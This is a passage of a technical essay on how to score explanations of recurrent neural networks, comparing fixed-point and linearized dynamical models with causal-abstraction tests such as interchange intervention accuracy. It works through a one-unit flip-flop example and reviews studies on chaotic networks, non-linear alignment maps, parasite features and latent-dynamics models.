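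Real recordings showed a similar gap. In recordings from 96 electrodes in a macaque's prefrontal cortex, with 12 stimulation sites, the nonlinear model's advantage in rollouts was largest on trials with stimulation. In one epilepsy patient, the two models reconstructed new trials from familiar stimulation sites equally well, but the nonlinear model's rollouts were more accurate. At a site excluded from training, its rollout accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. That comparison used ten trials, and the excluded site was only 3.5 mm from the nearest training site.

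These scores also don't measure the size of the response. Correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset, so a model that predicted every response at half its true strength would still score 1. That may be acceptable for identifying which areas respond to stimulation, but it would matter for choosing a dose. The same model would score 0.75 on the effect skill defined above.

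## Why can the scores disagree about the same network?

Scores can disagree because one explanation is better than the other, or because the scores test different things. A network with one unit makes it easy to tell which, since every number follows from a short formula. The network below is a constructed example, not one from the literature:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t))

The network is the one-unit flip-flop with an input weight of 1 instead of 3. Without input, it has stable fixed points at about ±0.9575 and an unstable one at 0. At the stable points, J is about 0.166 and B is about 0.083. The output is the sign of h. The causal graph has one memory variable, M, and the alignment map sets M to the sign of h.

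### One strong pulse

Suppose that a pulse of −4 arrives while h is at 0.9575. The network jumps to tanh(1.915 − 4), or about −0.970, and settles at −0.9575 within a few steps. The model linearized around the nearest stable point predicts

0.9575 + 0.083 × (−4) ≈ 0.625

and misses the flip. B is small because tanh is nearly flat at this point, and the linearized model treats it as equally flat everywhere. Its forecast would turn negative only for a pulse below about −11.5, while the network flips for any pulse below −1.92.

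Now suppose that this pulse arrives halfway through a run of 100 steps. The linearized model's one-step forecasts explain 97% of the variance of the next state. "No change" explains 96%, and the linearized model's improvement over it is only 0.32. In a rollout, the linearized model returns to +0.9575 after the pulse and stays there, so for half the run its error is about twice the distance of the stable points from 0. The variance explained is therefore roughly

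1 − (50 × 1.915²) / (100 × 0.9575²) = −1

which is worse than always predicting the mean.

The one-step figure also depends on how often the memory flips. If the memory flipped once, halfway through a run of 1,000 steps instead of 100 steps, the same linearized model would explain 99.7% of the variance but still miss the flip. Its improvement over "no change" would remain 0.32.

The causal graph predicts this run correctly. Since 2h always lies between −2 and 2, a pulse of +4 or −4 overwrites the memory from any state. If all swaps use resting states and only silence or strong pulses follow, the graph's IIA is 100%. This tests whether the sign of h is enough to predict the output. It can't show that M has a separate place in the network, because swapping the only unit replaces the whole hidden state.

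The graph can also score well on the trajectory score. If we translate M = ±1 back into h = ±0.9575 and run the graph through the 100 steps, it explains more than 99.99% of the variance in the rollout. So the disagreement in this case isn't just a matter of units, because the graph approximates the network better than the linearized model does for strong pulses.

### Three weak pulses

Next, pulses of −1 on three consecutive steps move the state h from 0.9575 to about 0.72, 0.42 and −0.16, so only the third pulse flips the sign. With no further input, h continues to −0.31, −0.55 and −0.80, and settles at −0.9575. If the pulses had stopped after two, it would have returned to +0.9575.

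A graph that leaves out the effect of weak pulses doesn't predict the flip. If weak pulses overwrite M in the graph, it predicts the flip two steps too early, and if only one or two pulses arrive, its memory stays wrong indefinitely.

No other rule for M would help, as a swap of h between two runs shows. The base run has just received two weak pulses and has h at 0.42, while the source run is at rest with h at 0.9575. M is +1 in both, so under any single rule for M, the graph must predict the same output whether or not the source's h replaces the base's. But when one more weak pulse arrives, the base's h goes to −0.16 without the swap and the memory flips, while with the swap it goes to 0.72 and the memory survives.

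Counting the weak pulses wouldn't be enough either. If two silent steps separate the pulses, h recovers to about 0.945 each time and never changes sign, however many pulses arrive. The count would have to fade during silence, which would make it start to resemble h.

The number of memory values a graph needs depends on the inputs it has to cover. Two are enough if the only inputs are 0, +4 and −4, but no finite number makes the graph exact if pulses can have any strength. For any two states h₁ < h₂, the pulse x = −(h₁ + h₂) sends the first to tanh(h₁ − h₂), which is negative, and the second to tanh(h₂ − h₁), which is positive. A graph that gives both states the same memory value therefore fails when one is swapped for the other.

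The fixed points do predict the flip when combined with the exact update, F. F gives a state of −0.16 after the third pulse, and the unstable point at 0 separates the states that settle at −0.9575 from those that settle at +0.9575. Since F is the network itself, the explanation deserves no credit for the correct values during the pulses. The explanation adds the claim that the sign of h after the pulses determines the final memory.

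Researchers can also search for fixed points with the input held at a particular value, as Sussillo and Barak did for a network that generates sine waves. With x held at −1, the one-unit network's only fixed point is at about −0.995, so enough consecutive pulses must flip a positive memory. With x held at −0.5, a stable point remains at about 0.80, and pulses of that size never flip a resting positive memory. The positive stable point disappears when x falls below about −0.53. Researchers can use these fixed points to predict whether repeated pulses will eventually flip the memory, but not how many pulses it takes.

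The linearized model does worse. From the true state of 0.42, the version that uses only the two stable points predicts 0.78 after the third pulse, but the correct value is −0.16. Including the unstable point at 0 corrects this prediction, because 0 is the fixed point nearest to 0.42. At 0, J is 2 and B is 1, so the model predicts 2 × 0.42 − 1 = −0.16.

The table compares the two 100-step runs. In the second, the three weak pulses begin halfway through.

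| Run and forecast | One-step variance of next state explained | Improvement over "no change" | Rollout variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pulse, linearized | 0.972 | 0.32 | −0.98 |
| Strong pulse, "no change" | 0.960 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Weak pulses, linearized at stable points | 0.983 | −1.26 | −0.93 |
| Weak pulses, linearized at all three points | 0.998 | 0.67 | −0.93 |
| Weak pulses, "no change" | 0.993 | 0 | −0.94 |

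Including the unstable point at 0 raises the improvement from −1.26 to 0.67 but doesn't change the rollout. Starting from 0.9575, the linearized model predicts 0.874, 0.861 and 0.858 after the three pulses, so it never gets close enough to 0 to use the linearization there. Even an endless series of weak pulses would lower its prediction only to about 0.858.

### Where the differences come from

The scores can disagree because they define error differently, measure it after different lengths of time, and test different states and inputs, which expose different details that the explanation leaves out.

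An error in h affects IIA only if it changes the output, which in the one-unit network means moving the state across 0. A forecast can be off by 0.9 and still have the right sign when the state is 0.9575, but an error of 0.06 can change the sign when the state is 0.05.

An explanation's score can depend heavily on the quantity being predicted. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves, with a constant input setting which of 51 frequencies it produced. In the middle of each oscillation, they found a fixed point with two unstable directions. The network's activity stayed far from these points, yet the frequency of the linearized oscillation closely matched the target frequency. A rollout of the linearization would match the network's trajectory much less well, because an unstable linear oscillation spirals outward without limit, whereas the network's sine wave keeps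 a constant amplitude.

The time horizon matters because one-step scores don't measure how the dynamics can later shrink or enlarge an error. Near a stable state, the dynamics shrink the error left by an imperfect swap. Near 0, they enlarge a difference of 0.001 more than a hundredfold in seven steps.

A long horizon can also hide a mistake. The graph in which any negative pulse overwrites M has the wrong rule for weak pulses. Yet with its values translated into ±0.9575, it explains 93% of the variance in the rollout on the run with three weak pulses, because it flips only two steps early and is right for most of the run. On a run with a single weak pulse, the same rule would make the graph wrong from the pulse onward.

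The intervention distribution can have an even larger effect. Suppose one weak pulse follows every swap, and the graph ignores weak pulses. If every source state is at rest, the graph's IIA is 100%. If the source states 0.9575, 0.72 and 0.42 are equally common, the IIA is 67%, because only 0.42 leads to a flip. If every source state is 0.42, the IIA is 0%.

Finally, each explanation leaves something out, and a test can reveal the omission only if the outcome depends on what was left out. The binary graph leaves out the magnitude of h, which doesn't matter for strong pulses but decides the outcome of weak ones. The linearized model leaves out the curvature of tanh, which matters in both runs. The three fixed points found with no input leave out what happens while a pulse is on, so describing the pulse's effect requires F or a separate search under that input. A researcher who compared the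 graph and the linearized model only on strong pulses would prefer the graph and have no reason to suspect that it fails on weak ones.

### A bad approximation or a bad account

A poor trajectory score is often ambiguous. The network may not work as the fixed points suggest, or the fixed points may be right but the linear approximation around them too crude. In the one-unit network, the approximation is clearly the problem, because the exact update confirms that 0 separates the two memories. In the network described earlier whose memory decays by 1% per step, the explanation itself is wrong, and a better approximation could not correct its claim that there are two stable states.

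Sussillo and Barak give a criterion for when to trust a linearization. The first-order term should be larger than the second-order term that the approximation drops, and, at a slow point, also larger than the point's own movement. For the one-unit network, let u be the change in the input to tanh relative to the fixed point h*:

u = 2(h − h*) + x

The first-order term is (1 − h*²)u and the second-order term is −h*(1 − h*²)u², so the size of the second relative to the first is |h* u|. This ratio is 3.8 for the strong pulse, so the linearization can't be expected to be accurate there. For the three weak pulses, it is 0.96, 1.4 and 2.0 when the model uses the stable point at 0.9575. At the unstable point, h* is 0, so the second-order term vanishes, and for the third weak pulse the next term is less than 1% of the first. By this criterion, the third is the only weak pulse that a linearization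 can predict well, using the unstable point.

The researcher can also do this check in a large network by computing the second-order term at the states and inputs of the test. A low score with a large second-order term is evidence against the linearization, but not yet against the fixed points. The researcher can test the fixed points by running the exact update from states on each side of a proposed boundary and seeing where the activity settles.

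Maheswaranathan and colleagues' sentiment LSTM seems to be a real case of a useful account with a bad approximation. They proposed that the network adds up evidence along a line attractor, and they tested several consequences of this besides the quick settling without input. If the account is right, the curve of fixed points should line up with the readout weights, and it did. The slowest direction of J at each fixed point should also point along the curve, and it usually came close.

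Another check was whether words push the state in the right way. It used ℓᵀBx, where x is the input vector for a word and ℓ is the left eigenvector for the slowest direction. This number measures how much of the word's immediate effect enters the slow direction, where the network can retain it. It was close to zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. The same pattern appeared, with few exceptions, in four architectures and three sets of reviews. One exception was a simple recurrent network with an unstable oscillation.

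None of these checks requires an accurate long rollout, so their results don't conflict with the linearized LSTM's poor classification. Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute that poor classification to accumulated approximation errors rather than to the limits of linear models.

"Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" concludes that the network mostly counts positive and negative words, which could be written as a causal graph with one running total. A classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% accuracy on the Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, so such a graph might reproduce the LSTM's verdicts better than the linearized network does. But accuracy alone is weak evidence about the LSTM's internals. A direct test would replace the state's position along the line attractor with its position in another review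 and check whether the verdict changes as the running total predicts.

Smith and colleagues suggest using their jointly trained JSLDS to find the limits of fixed-point explanations. They expect it to fail only if switching between linearizations around fixed points cannot describe the network well. If so, a poor JSLDS score would be evidence against a fixed-point explanation of that network. But joint training can also fail for other reasons, such as a badly chosen weight on one of its losses, which weakens that evidence.

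How researchers encode the inputs also affects this kind of test. For their three-bit memory task, Smith and colleagues gave each memory separate input lines for positive and negative pulses so that the models would not have to respond nonlinearly to the inputs. In the one-unit network, the linearized model misses the strong pulse entirely because of the input's nonlinear effect. A linearized model may therefore do better on a version of the task whose inputs don't require a nonlinear response, even if the memory mechanism is equally nonlinear.

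### Nearly correct models of chaotic networks

When a network is chaotic, a long rollout is a misleading test of even a nearly perfect explanation, whether that explanation is a causal model or a dynamical one.

Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues studied the causal case in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025). They represented simulated physical systems as causal models unrolled in time and estimated the hidden states, noise and parameters from noisy observations. Then they asked what would have happened if the starting state had been different. For the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems, they changed one coordinate of the starting state by only 0.0001.

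The estimates for the original run were accurate, but the predictions for the altered run of the Lorenz system went wrong after about 500 steps with the true parameters, 300 with estimated parameters, and 10 with parameters drawn at random from the estimated range. For logistic growth, a non-chaotic model of a population that levels off, the predictions stayed close even after a much larger change.

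The contrast resembles the one between one-step and rollout scores. Observations keep correcting the estimate of the original run, but there are none to correct the altered run. Part of the error also comes from the comparison itself, because Aalaila and colleagues included the inferred noise in their predictions but left noise out of the reference trajectory. In a chaotic system, the predictions and the reference would eventually diverge even if the inferred noise were perfect. The result with true parameters is therefore weaker evidence than the earlier failures with uncertain parameters.

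Yu and Huang (2025), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, tested recurrent networks directly. They created a "teacher" network of 200 units with random weights W and followed

h(t+1) = 0.99 h(t) + 0.01 W tanh(h(t))

Yu and Huang trained a "student" network with the same form as the teacher to predict the teacher's next state, using the first 500 steps of 100 runs. They then started both networks from the same state and let the student run on its own predictions.

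The outcome depended on the gain g, which sets the typical size of the weights. In very large networks, activity decays to zero when g is below 1 and becomes chaotic when g is above 1, although smaller networks can settle into regular oscillations near the transition. At g = 0.8, the student recovered the weights and predicted the trajectories. At g = 1.2, it also predicted the teacher's oscillations. At g = 2, the one-step error and the error in the weights again became very small, but the trajectories matched only at first, then separated at different times for different units.

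The student's explanation at g = 2 was almost correct, with the right equation and nearly the right weights, but a long rollout would still give it a bad score. Yu and Huang call the cause structural chaos. The two networks start in the same state, but their slightly different weights produce a small difference in state after one step, which the dynamics then amplify. Their theory for large random networks predicts the same change at g = 1, with the distance between the two trajectories going to zero below that value and growing above it.

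They estimate how long the predictions remain useful as

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/e₁)

where λ is the rate at which the trajectories separate, δ is the largest acceptable error and e₁ is the distance between the trajectories after the first step. Halving e₁ adds only (ln 2)/λ to the useful time, no matter how small e₁ already is. In their simulations, more training data lengthened the useful time at first, but the gains then levelled off.

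Good prediction in the quiet phase is also weaker evidence of correct weights than it seems, because all of these networks decay to zero when g is well below 1. Even a student with completely different weights would eventually match the teacher. At g = 2, a student can have almost the right weights and its activity will still diverge from the teacher's.

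## Can a wrong explanation earn a high score?

A wrong explanation can earn a high score, whether it is a causal graph or a dynamical model. With a causal graph, the alignment map may perform computations that the network doesn't. A dynamical model fitted to recorded activity may reproduce that activity with the wrong dynamics. A nearly correct model of a chaotic network can also get a very poor rollout score, but a misleadingly high score is harder to notice because a researcher who gets one has little reason to keep looking.

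### An alignment map that does the work

Suppose a network reads two bits, p and q, and outputs p. Its two hidden units hold the inputs, so h = (p, q), and it outputs 1 if the first unit exceeds 0.5. A false causal graph can give the same output as the network for all four inputs. It first computes R, which is 1 if p and q differ and 0 otherwise, and then outputs 1 if R and q differ.

However, the graph is wrong about swaps. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (0, 1), the swap changes R from 0 to 1, so the graph predicts an output of 1, although p is 0 in both runs.

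No linear alignment map can make this graph fit the network. With (0, 0) as the base, the graph predicts an output of 1 for the sources (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1). Under a linear map, the value of the first unit after the swap is a weighted sum of the source's two bits. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise this sum above 0.5, then (1, 1) raises it above 1, and the network outputs 1 where the graph predicts 0.

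An unrestricted map can make the fit perfect. Suppose we number the inputs from 1 to 4 and use a map that translates each hidden state into two coordinates that both equal the input's number, so (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), (0, 1) becomes (2, 2), and so on. We assign the first coordinate to R. Swapping it between two different inputs gives one of twelve mixed pairs, such as (2, 1), that never occur in ordinary runs. The map has to translate each mixed pair back into a hidden state, but we can choose any hidden state. For each pair, we look up the graph's prediction and choose a hidden state from which the network gives that output. The IIA is then 100% because we built the graph's answers into the map.

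Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a map exists for any causal graph and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the graph its own coordinate, in an order that respects the graph's arrows, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
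- The network solves the task, so that it agrees with the graph when nobody intervenes.

The proof works like the example. Each coordinate stores the whole input as a single real number, and the map sends every mixed state to a hidden state that produces the desired output.

These conditions are fairly weak. The second can fail in networks whose layers discard information, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy it, if we ignore rounding.

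The theorem covers networks that receive their whole input at the first layer. In a recurrent network, more inputs usually arrive after the swap, so the hidden state given by the map must produce the right outputs for every possible continuation. Sometimes no such state exists. For example, a graph might predict that after a certain swap, later pulses no longer change the memory of the one-unit flip-flop. No value of h can produce this, because one step later h always lies between −1 and 1, and a full pulse then overwrites it. Recurrence can therefore keep a false graph from scoring well, but not if the swap comes after the last input, as it did in the networks that repeated sequences of tokens.

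### High scores on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find these maps. To test this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality task from the original DAS experiments, in which a feed-forward network compares two pairs of objects. Their nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks of adjustable size.

Linear maps produced the familiar pattern, in which the IIA of the equality variables fell substantially by the third layer. A researcher using only these maps might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and then discards them. With a large nonlinear map, however, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, where chance is 50%.

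They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The causal graph has one variable, recording whether the first or the second person named is the giver. Only the two largest of the four model sizes learned the task, yet the nonlinear maps aligned the graph perfectly with untrained models of every size. An untrained model can produce each name from some hidden state, and the map can learn which states those are. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

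The maps failed in two cases. On the equality task, a graph that stored only the first object stayed at about 50% with every type of map, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to represent it. The maps worked on test examples they had not been trained on, but they failed on the recipient task when the test sentences contained new names. They had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a variable that the model uses for any name. Splitting the examples by name is therefore a stronger test than splitting them at random. For a counting network, the equivalent would be to fit the map on some counts and test it on others.

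### What a restriction on the map costs

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. This makes the claim that a network implements a graph less trivial, as the two-bit example shows. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA also followed the model's accuracy during training much more closely than the nonlinear map's did. But the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

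But a linear map can miss a correct graph if the network's code is nonlinear. This happened with the small GRUs with onion representations, where linear subspaces scored close to zero even though the networks did store tokens by position. Sutter and colleagues call this conflict the non-linear representation dilemma. Without the assumption of linearity, they see no principled way to decide when a map is too complex. Researchers never settled the same question about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activity. Some compared a probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, and others penalized complex probes. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear code.

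However, a nonlinear map can also be restrictive. The formula for the onion code, for example, has content because it is specific enough to fail. The dilemma is most serious when a researcher has no such hypothesis and makes the map more flexible until the score is high.

### Parasite features

A linear map can also give a false graph a high score. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. One direction of its hidden state has the value n, and the next verb is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. An added unit, g, is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman. Because g has no outgoing connections, it can't affect anything the model does.

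Now consider the absurd graph in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number. Choose the alignment map

a = g
b = n − g

which is linear and invertible, and assign a to gender. A sentence about one man has g = −1 and n = −1, so a = −1 and b = 0. A sentence about one woman has g = +1 and n = −1, so a = +1. If we copy her a into his sentence, a is 1 and b is still 0. Translating back gives g = a = 1 and n = a + b = 1, so the verb becomes plural, just as the graph predicts. The unit g still has no influence on the verb. The map moved n when it translated the swap back.

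A parasite feature combines two directions that the map connects but the network doesn't. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups. Pushing the state along the steering direction changes the output.

A slightly more general map, b = n − kg, shows when this works. Swapping a then adds k(g_source − g_base) to n. Suppose that g differs by at least D between the groups and by at most s within a group. Suppose also that a push of more than P along the steering direction always produces the intended output, and that a push of less than p never changes the output. The swap then behaves as the graph predicts if kD > P and ks < p, or

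P/D < k < p/s.

A suitable k exists whenever the groups are compact enough and far enough apart. Sutter and colleagues prove one version of this for general linear maps and another, with stricter conditions, for rotations.

In the experiments, rotations followed by a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates were enough to make gender control verb number in a Pythia model. But nobody would propose a graph in which gender controls verb number, and that graph fails on ordinary sentences even without a swap.

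Their second case is more worrying because researchers had considered its graph plausible. When the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers, it might store a variable that records whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that controlled the answer with high accuracy.

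Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to think it was a parasite feature. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. Removing both directions from the hidden state lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% success.

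The third is the most convincing, because no sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 7. The removal test is weaker because models can compensate for lost components. The small drop in that test may also be real, since removing random pairs of directions left the accuracy at 99.12% on average. Even if the feature is a parasite, the model may still store a carry in some nonlinear form.

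The definition also has a gap because it requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues use informally. Researchers had already disagreed about a related illusion, in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues considered such interventions unfaithful, while Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect isn't necessarily a problem. With parasite features, the question is whether the network itself connects the two directions. The answer is clear for gender and verb number but much less clear for a carry and the tens digit.

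For recurrent networks, a high IIA obtained with a general linear map needs a further check. Grant and colleagues used maps of this kind to recover a count from the Same-Object GRUs. One control is to train the same type of map on a deliberately absurd graph, such as one in which swapping the count changes an unrelated part of the output. If the absurd graph scores as well as the proposed one, the score is little evidence for either.

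### The wrong cause within a limited range

Even with a simple, fixed map, a graph can pass every test on a limited range of inputs and still show the wrong cause. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B. It copies A to an intermediate unit C and copies C to the output, so B has no effect. Suppose also that A and B are always equal in the data, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

In a false graph, B sets C and C sets the output. Without interventions, the graph predicts every value correctly because B always equals A. It also matches the network when an experimenter sets C to 0 or 1. The graph is therefore a valid causal abstraction for interventions on C, although B has no effect on the network. The graph fails on the input (1, 0), where it predicts an output of 0 but the network outputs 1.

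One objection is that a graph is always valid only relative to a range of inputs. If a graph fits a network on a finite set of inputs, we can build a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on a new one. No test on the original set could distinguish the two networks, so it seems unfair to penalize the graph for failing outside its range. On this view, the graph should come with the condition "if A = B".

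That condition corrects the predictions but not the explanation, because even when both inputs are 1, A causes the output and B doesn't. The false graph is good enough if the aim is only to predict the network on familiar inputs, but it is wrong about how the network produces its output, even on those inputs. That error is why it fails on (1, 0).

The same problem can easily arise in sequence tasks. If a network has to count every token it reads, the count always equals the number of steps so far, so an experimenter can't tell which of the two the network is tracking. Adding filler tokens that the network shouldn't count would make the two numbers differ. With a trained network, it is usually easy to choose inputs that separate candidate causes in this way, but harder to think of the alternative cause in the first place.

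### Tests that disagree with one another

Other tests of a causal graph exist, and each can accept a hypothesis that another rejects. A full test of causal abstraction would compare every variable in the graph with the corresponding part of the network after each intervention. IIA is a weaker test because it compares only the final outputs.

Causal scrubbing also replaces activity in the network with activity from other runs, but it makes only replacements that shouldn't matter according to the graph. For example, if the graph has a single variable that records whether a number is even, the activity for 4 may replace the activity for 8. The test then compares the network's average performance before and after the replacements.

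A test of local consistency checks one step of the computation at a time. It learns a map from network activity to each variable, then checks whether the network's next step and the graph's next step give the same value.

The table gives the typical verdicts on three faulty hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The graph includes an invented mechanism that doesn't affect the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
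| The graph passes the whole input along and never computes the output | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The network averages two identical circuits and the graph includes only one | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |

In the first row, IIA and causal scrubbing miss the invented mechanism because they compare only outputs. In the second row, causal scrubbing has nothing to replace because, according to the graph, every detail of the input matters. In the third row, the local test finds no error because the included circuit computes each step correctly. IIA does find one, because swapping one circuit moves the average only halfway to the value the graph predicts.

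Full causal abstraction is usually the strictest test in this table, but causal scrubbing can be stricter. Causal scrubbing can give each path from input to output a different input, which creates combinations of activity that the other tests never produce. A graph may fail only on those combinations. But causal scrubbing compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

The local test also differs from the others because it does not measure how errors accumulate. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, with 64-bit numbers, and the graph describes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local error is tiny. But after an early intervention, rounding errors grow until the outputs no longer match, and the graph fails both IIA and causal scrubbing. One-step and rollout errors differ in the same way for a dynamical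 explanation.

Accepting only graphs that pass every test would reject some useful explanations. The graph that includes only one of two identical circuits explains how the network gets its answer in ordinary runs, but not what happens when someone silences a circuit. The omission is a fault only if the explanation is supposed to cover silencing too.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong dynamics

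Dynamical explanations have a similar problem when researchers must infer the dynamics from recordings. They usually fit a state-space model, similar to the one that Tolle and colleagues used for stimulation experiments:

z(t+1) = z(t) + f(z(t))
predicted firing rates = exp(r(z(t)))

Here z holds the latent variables, f determines how they change at each step, and the readout r translates them into neural activity. Training rewards the model for reproducing the recordings. Researchers then look for the fixed points of f, assuming that a model that reproduces the activity well also has the right dynamics.

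The assumption can fail if some changes in z have no effect on the predicted activity. For example, a model might reproduce the one-unit flip-flop with one latent variable that has the correct three fixed points. If we add a second latent variable that has three fixed points of its own and that the readout ignores, the model has nine fixed points, one for each combination, but its reconstruction stays exactly the same.

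In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) found that trained models do contain such unused directions. They simulated 12 neurons whose activity came from the Arneodo system, which has three variables and three fixed points. In one experiment, the true readout was linear apart from the final exponential, and they fitted models with linear readouts and up to ten latent variables. Models with more than three latent variables reconstructed the activity best. But the readouts of the ten-variable models had an average effective rank of only 3.74, so about six of the ten latent dimensions had no effect on the predicted activity. Such dimensions can still improve the reconstruction by influencing the other latent variables at later steps.

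Versteeg and colleagues address this with an injective readout, which gives different predicted activity for any two different latent states. Invented activity would then show up in the predictions and make them worse. Their version, called ODIN, pads the latent state with zeros until it has one number per neuron, then transforms the result in 20 small steps. The resulting readout is only approximately injective.

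For the main comparison, they gave each simulated neuron a curved response and fitted models with three kinds of readout: linear, an ordinary neural network, and injective. They scored each model by its State R², the share of variance in the inferred latent states that a linear function of the true states can explain. The score falls when the inferred states contain activity that the true states don't account for. With the correct number of latent variables, State R² was 0.70 for the linear readout, 0.89 for the ordinary network and 0.93 for the injective readout. With more variables than necessary, it fell quickly for the ordinary network but stayed high for the injective readout. A different injective design gave similar results, which suggests that injectivity itself was responsible for the high scores.

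A high State R² has to come with good reconstruction, since a model that recovered only one of the three true variables could still get a perfect State R².

The fixed-point results were more mixed. With three latent variables, the models with linear and injective readouts both found three fixed points in roughly the right places, but the linear model missed the rotation around the central one. A different choice of coordinates can't explain this error, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the eigenvalues at a fixed point unchanged. However, the linear model needed many more than three variables to reach its best reconstruction, so this isn't a clean example of the wrong dynamics earning a high score. The model with an ordinary network as its readout found the fixed points about as accurately as ODIN did.

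The true dynamics behind recordings from a monkey's motor cortex were unknown, so Versteeg and colleagues compared how many latent variables each model needed. With 10 variables, ODIN predicted the activity of neurons withheld from its input better than a linear-readout model with 25, scoring 0.333 against 0.287 bits per spike. A smaller model is easier to interpret, but this result doesn't show that ODIN's fixed points are the brain's. An older type of model with 100 variables predicted the withheld neurons even better. ODIN also assumes that no outside inputs arrive during a trial, so its internal dynamics would have to account for the effect of any input pulse.

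Fitted models can also get the speed of the dynamics wrong. *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, compared networks trained on a decision task with models fitted to data, using a benchmark that scores models on their underlying dynamics as well as their output. The fitted models could match the data without preserving the trained networks' characteristic timescales. State R² was reliable for low-dimensional models, while measures of functional similarity, such as the match in firing rates, were reliable for all the models. The State R² of Versteeg and colleagues' larger models is therefore somewhat harder to interpret.

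Timescales are easy to get wrong because a model with the wrong timescale can still forecast the next step well. If a network's slowest eigenvalue is 0.99 and the fitted model's is 0.98, their forecasts for the next step differ by only 1% of the displacement. After 175 steps, 17% of the original displacement remains in the network and 3% in the model. Short trials with noisy data may not distinguish the two, even though the displacement takes twice as long to decay in the network.

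### Checking the dynamics against F

These failures arise because the researchers don't know the true update rule. An analyst of a trained network knows this rule, F, and can check a proposed fixed point h* by running the network for one step from h* and measuring how far the state moves. The invented fixed points in the nine-point example would fail this check, because they depend on a variable that the network doesn't have. The Jacobian of F also gives the network's true timescales near h*.

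The analyst can use F to show that a fixed point exists, but not that the network uses it. Sussillo and Barak needed their additional test with gradually larger pulses to show that. The analyst also loses the advantage of having F by fitting a smaller model to the network's activity and then studying only that model. Such a fit can miss how the network responds to perturbations, which differed between the twin networks even though their activity matched. To avoid this, the analyst has to translate the smaller model's fixed points back into hidden states and test them with F.

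## Can one error measure cover both kinds of explanation?

The test for an exact causal abstraction works for both kinds of explanation. For a recurrent network, one way to get the explanation's next state is to run the network for one step and translate the resulting hidden state into a state of the explanation. The other is to translate the original hidden state first and then apply the explanation's rule. The error is the size of the difference between the two results. A causal graph already includes everything this test needs, but a linearized model needs two additions.

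### The linearized model as a causal explanation

A linearized model looks much like a causal model. Its variables are the predicted states ĥ(0), ĥ(1) and so on, and its rule computes each one from the previous state and the input. Setting ĥ(5) to some value and applying the rule from there is an ordinary intervention.

The equations don't specify which change in the network this intervention stands for, so the researcher has to add an alignment map and a set of permitted interventions. In the simplest version, each unit of ĥ stands for the corresponding unit of h, and the researcher may set h to any state within a certain distance of the fixed point. If only states from ordinary runs are permitted, the same equations amount to a weaker claim. In either case, the linearized model now predicts the effect of every permitted intervention, and an experiment can refute it.

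### The consistency condition

The explanation's variables are v = τ(h), where τ is the alignment map, and its rule G updates them by v(t+1) = G(v(t), x(t)).

Suppose an experimenter sets the hidden state to h and supplies the input x. The network moves to F(h, x), which translates to τ(F(h, x)). The translated intervention sets v to τ(h), and the explanation moves to G(τ(h), x). The explanation is consistent with the network if

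τ(F(h, x)) = G(τ(h), x)

for every permitted h and x. One step is enough, because F and G both repeat. If F(h, x) is also a permitted state, then with the next input x′

τ(F(F(h, x), x′)) = G(τ(F(h, x)), x′) = G(G(τ(h), x), x′)

and so on for later steps. An explanation that meets the condition exactly therefore has no rollout error, as long as the network never leaves the permitted states.

The condition can also rule out an alignment map before anyone has proposed a G. If two hidden states have the same translation, the right-hand side is the same for both, so their next states must have the same translation too. If they don't, no G can satisfy the condition with that map.

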